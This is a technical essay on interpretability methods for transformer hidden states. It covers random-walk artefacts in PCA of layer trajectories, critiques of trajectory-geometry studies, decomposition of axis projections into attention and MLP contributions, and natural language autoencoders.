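Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis does to such a walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. They were interested in how a network's weights change during training, but the mathematics is the same. For a long walk of $n$ steps, component $k$ accounts for a share

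$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance, and the walk's position on it is proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component accounts for 61 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent. These shares are almost the same for a walk with only 33 points, which is the number of states in a 32-layer model, counting the input. At step $t$ of $n$, with $\theta = \pi t/n$, the position on the first component is proportional to $\cos\theta$ and the position on the second to $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Plotting the second against the first therefore always gives a U-shaped parabola, even though the steps are purely random.

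This happens because every step stays in the running sum, so slow changes build up more variance than fast ones. The slowest pattern runs from one end of the walk to the other, and the next slowest goes out and comes back. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the effect remains when the walk has a constant drift. The first component follows the drift, and the later ones behave like those of a walk without drift.

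The informal experiment with Llama 2 7B, which computed vectors for traits such as short-sightedness at every layer, produced plots of this kind. The vectors from the first seven or so layers fell close together, and the rest followed a rough upside-down U that peaked around layer 11 or 12. A difference-of-means vector is also a running sum, because each layer's vector equals the previous layer's plus the difference between the two groups' average updates. One should therefore expect a U shape for any trait.

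The same explanation partly accounts for why, in that experiment, vectors from neighbouring layers resemble each other more from about layer 11 onwards. In a random walk that starts at zero, later positions look stable only because each new step is small compared with the sum so far. The cosine between the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is about $\sqrt{s/t}$ for $s < t$, which gives 0.71 between steps 1 and 2, 0.96 between steps 11 and 12, and 0.98 between steps 30 and 31.

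The random walk does not explain everything in the plots. With equal steps, the parabola turns halfway, at layer 16 of 32. An earlier turn could mean that the direction changes fastest in early layers, or that something related to the traits happens there. One could check by simulating many random walks with the step sizes measured in the model and seeing where they turn.

A trajectory along a labelled axis needs to be compared with a random walk. On a fixed axis, a random walk of 32 equal steps typically ends $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, steps from its starting point, and it often stays on one side of that point for a long time. A curve that rises by that much over the whole model is not enough to show that the layers are moving the hidden state in a common direction.

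### Length, turning angle and convergence

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measure the path that a prompt's hidden states follow through the full space, rather than along concept axes. They use 150 short prompts and three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They define a path's length as the sum of the distances between hidden states at successive layers, and its curvature as the average angle between one step and the next. Curvature was 41 to 48 degrees for prompts that require several steps of reasoning and 15 to 18 degrees for small variations in wording. They suggest that curvature reflects how complex the computation is.

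Two of their controls are relevant to the random-walk explanation, but neither rules it out. One shuffles the order of the layers, which makes the effects vanish. But shuffling destroys the regularity of any running sum, including a random walk. It would make a 32-step random walk about three times as long and increase its turning angles. The other control uses an untrained network, in which neighbouring layers have a cosine above 0.92 throughout, compared with only 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of trained GPT-2's layers. The untrained network's hidden states barely change between layers, so this control doesn't show what random steps of realistic size would do.

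The reported angles do rule out the simplest random walk. In a space with many dimensions, independent steps are nearly perpendicular, so the average turn would be about 90 degrees. A walk with drift is still possible. If each step consists of the same drift of length $b$ plus an independent part of length $s$, the angle $\phi$ between successive steps satisfies

$$\cos\phi = \frac{b^2}{b^2+s^2}$$

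An independent part 0.64 times as long as the drift gives a 45-degree turn, and one 0.22 times as long gives a 17-degree turn. Both families of prompts could therefore follow straight lines with different amounts of noise. The noise could differ because of prompt length or pooling, since the researchers read single-word prompts at one token and averaged over the tokens of longer ones.

A better control would build artificial paths by starting from a prompt's first state and adding, at each layer, the update that another prompt from the same family received there. This keeps realistic step sizes and any shared drift but breaks the link between one prompt's successive steps. If the artificial reasoning paths turn as much as the real ones, the angle isn't evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

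The convergence result is harder to explain by a random walk, because independent random steps would not group prompts from the same category, such as animals, together. Pandey and colleagues subtract the average distance within a category from the average distance between that category and other prompts. This index peaks at 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when they shuffle the category labels. The index needs those labels, although the researchers present their measures as label-free. They also overstate the result when they describe "attractors", because the index can rise while prompts within a category move apart. If the distance within the category grew from 0.2 to 0.4 while the distance to other prompts grew from 0.2 to 0.9, the index would rise from 0 to 0.5.

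The paper also reports that the two senses of words like "bank" end up about five times as far apart as they began. The caption of the plot for this result mentions "mock data", so the result needs confirmation.

### From a curve to components

A fixed axis does allow one further step towards the computation. Since the hidden state is a sum, the total change in position splits exactly into the contributions of the model's parts. If $a_{l,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $l$ and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP block, then over $L$ layers

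$$u\cdot h_L - u\cdot h_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_j u\cdot a_{l,j} + u\cdot m_l\right)$$

Take the toy axis (0.6, 0.8) and the state (2, 1), which has position 2, and suppose that one layer has two heads:

| Component | Vector it adds | Contribution to position |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Head 2 | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| MLP block | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Whole layer | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

The curve shows a rise from 2 to 4. The table shows that the MLP block contributed most of it and that one head contributed in the opposite direction. A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so one can also find which earlier token supplied the 0.6. This helps to distinguish copying from looking up. As with whole curves, it is safer to break down the gap between positive and negative texts than the position of one text.

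One informal study broke down axes for legal principles by model component. Claude scored how much the rulings in 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases depended on each of five principles, including free expression and privacy. The author then gave several models the facts of each case and used ridge regression to predict the scores from the last token's hidden state. For Gemma 2 27B, the author used the regression weights as axes and projected each component's output onto them. Eight of the ten components most closely related to the scores were attention components. The attention output of layer 22 had an average correlation of 0.88 with the scores. Single heads had lower correlations, and those with the highest attended mostly to words outside a list of legal keywords. The author concludes that many heads together assemble the principles from the whole text.

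That may be right, but there were only 49 cases. The shuffled-label tests support the claim that the principles are readable, but the decomposition still needs its own test on held-out cases. Steering along the axes towards a principle made it appear in 11 of 25 rulings that had not mentioned it, but steering away from one removed it in only 5 cases and made it more prominent in 7.

Even a sound decomposition can show that a head wrote 0.6 units along the axis, but not why the head attended to a particular token or why that token's state contained what it did. It also counts only direct contributions. If a head in layer 5 writes something at right angles to the axis that later causes an MLP block in layer 20 to write 2 units along it, the decomposition gives the head a score of 0 and attributes all 2 units to the MLP block. Removing the head and running the model again could reveal the head's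 indirect effect.

Normalisation also makes the sum differ from what the model uses. After the layer in the table, the state is (4, 2), with position 4 and length 4.47, so its cosine with the axis is 0.89. Suppose the next component adds (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the axis. The position is still 4, but the new state (8, −1) has length 8.06, so the cosine falls to 0.50. The component contributes zero along the axis but nearly halves what the next block receives along it. This matters most near the output, where Haim and McNamee found that the directions of hidden states determine which token the model predicts, while their lengths contain information about the context that doesn't determine the prediction.

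### Questions nobody thought to ask

All these methods start from a label the researcher chose. A valence axis returns a valence reading for a tax form, a love letter or a computer program, and that reading doesn't show whether another concept would describe the hidden state better.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no such label. One copy of the model receives a single hidden state and writes a short description of it. A second copy, cut off after the layer the state came from, turns the description back into a vector. The two copies are trained to make this vector close to the original. In three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

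The method can find things nobody would have built an axis for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply or any obvious clue in the message, which suggested the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

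But the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes, and claims that recur over several tokens, more than single statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the errors in a Qwen model by rewarding true claims during a short final stage of training. When they gave this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

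Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description can contain enough information to rebuild a hidden state and still be wrong about what the state does. They are right that reconstruction alone can't show whether the description is correct, but interventions provide some evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and steered the model with the resulting difference, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

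These autoencoders don't recover the computation either. Each one usually reads a single layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show how layers combine their results or which algorithm the model runs. Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test, in which they gave a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether the description of its hidden state showed whether the wrong mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, neither an axis nor a description in words could show whether the mark caused the error, and finding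 out would require running the model again without the mark.
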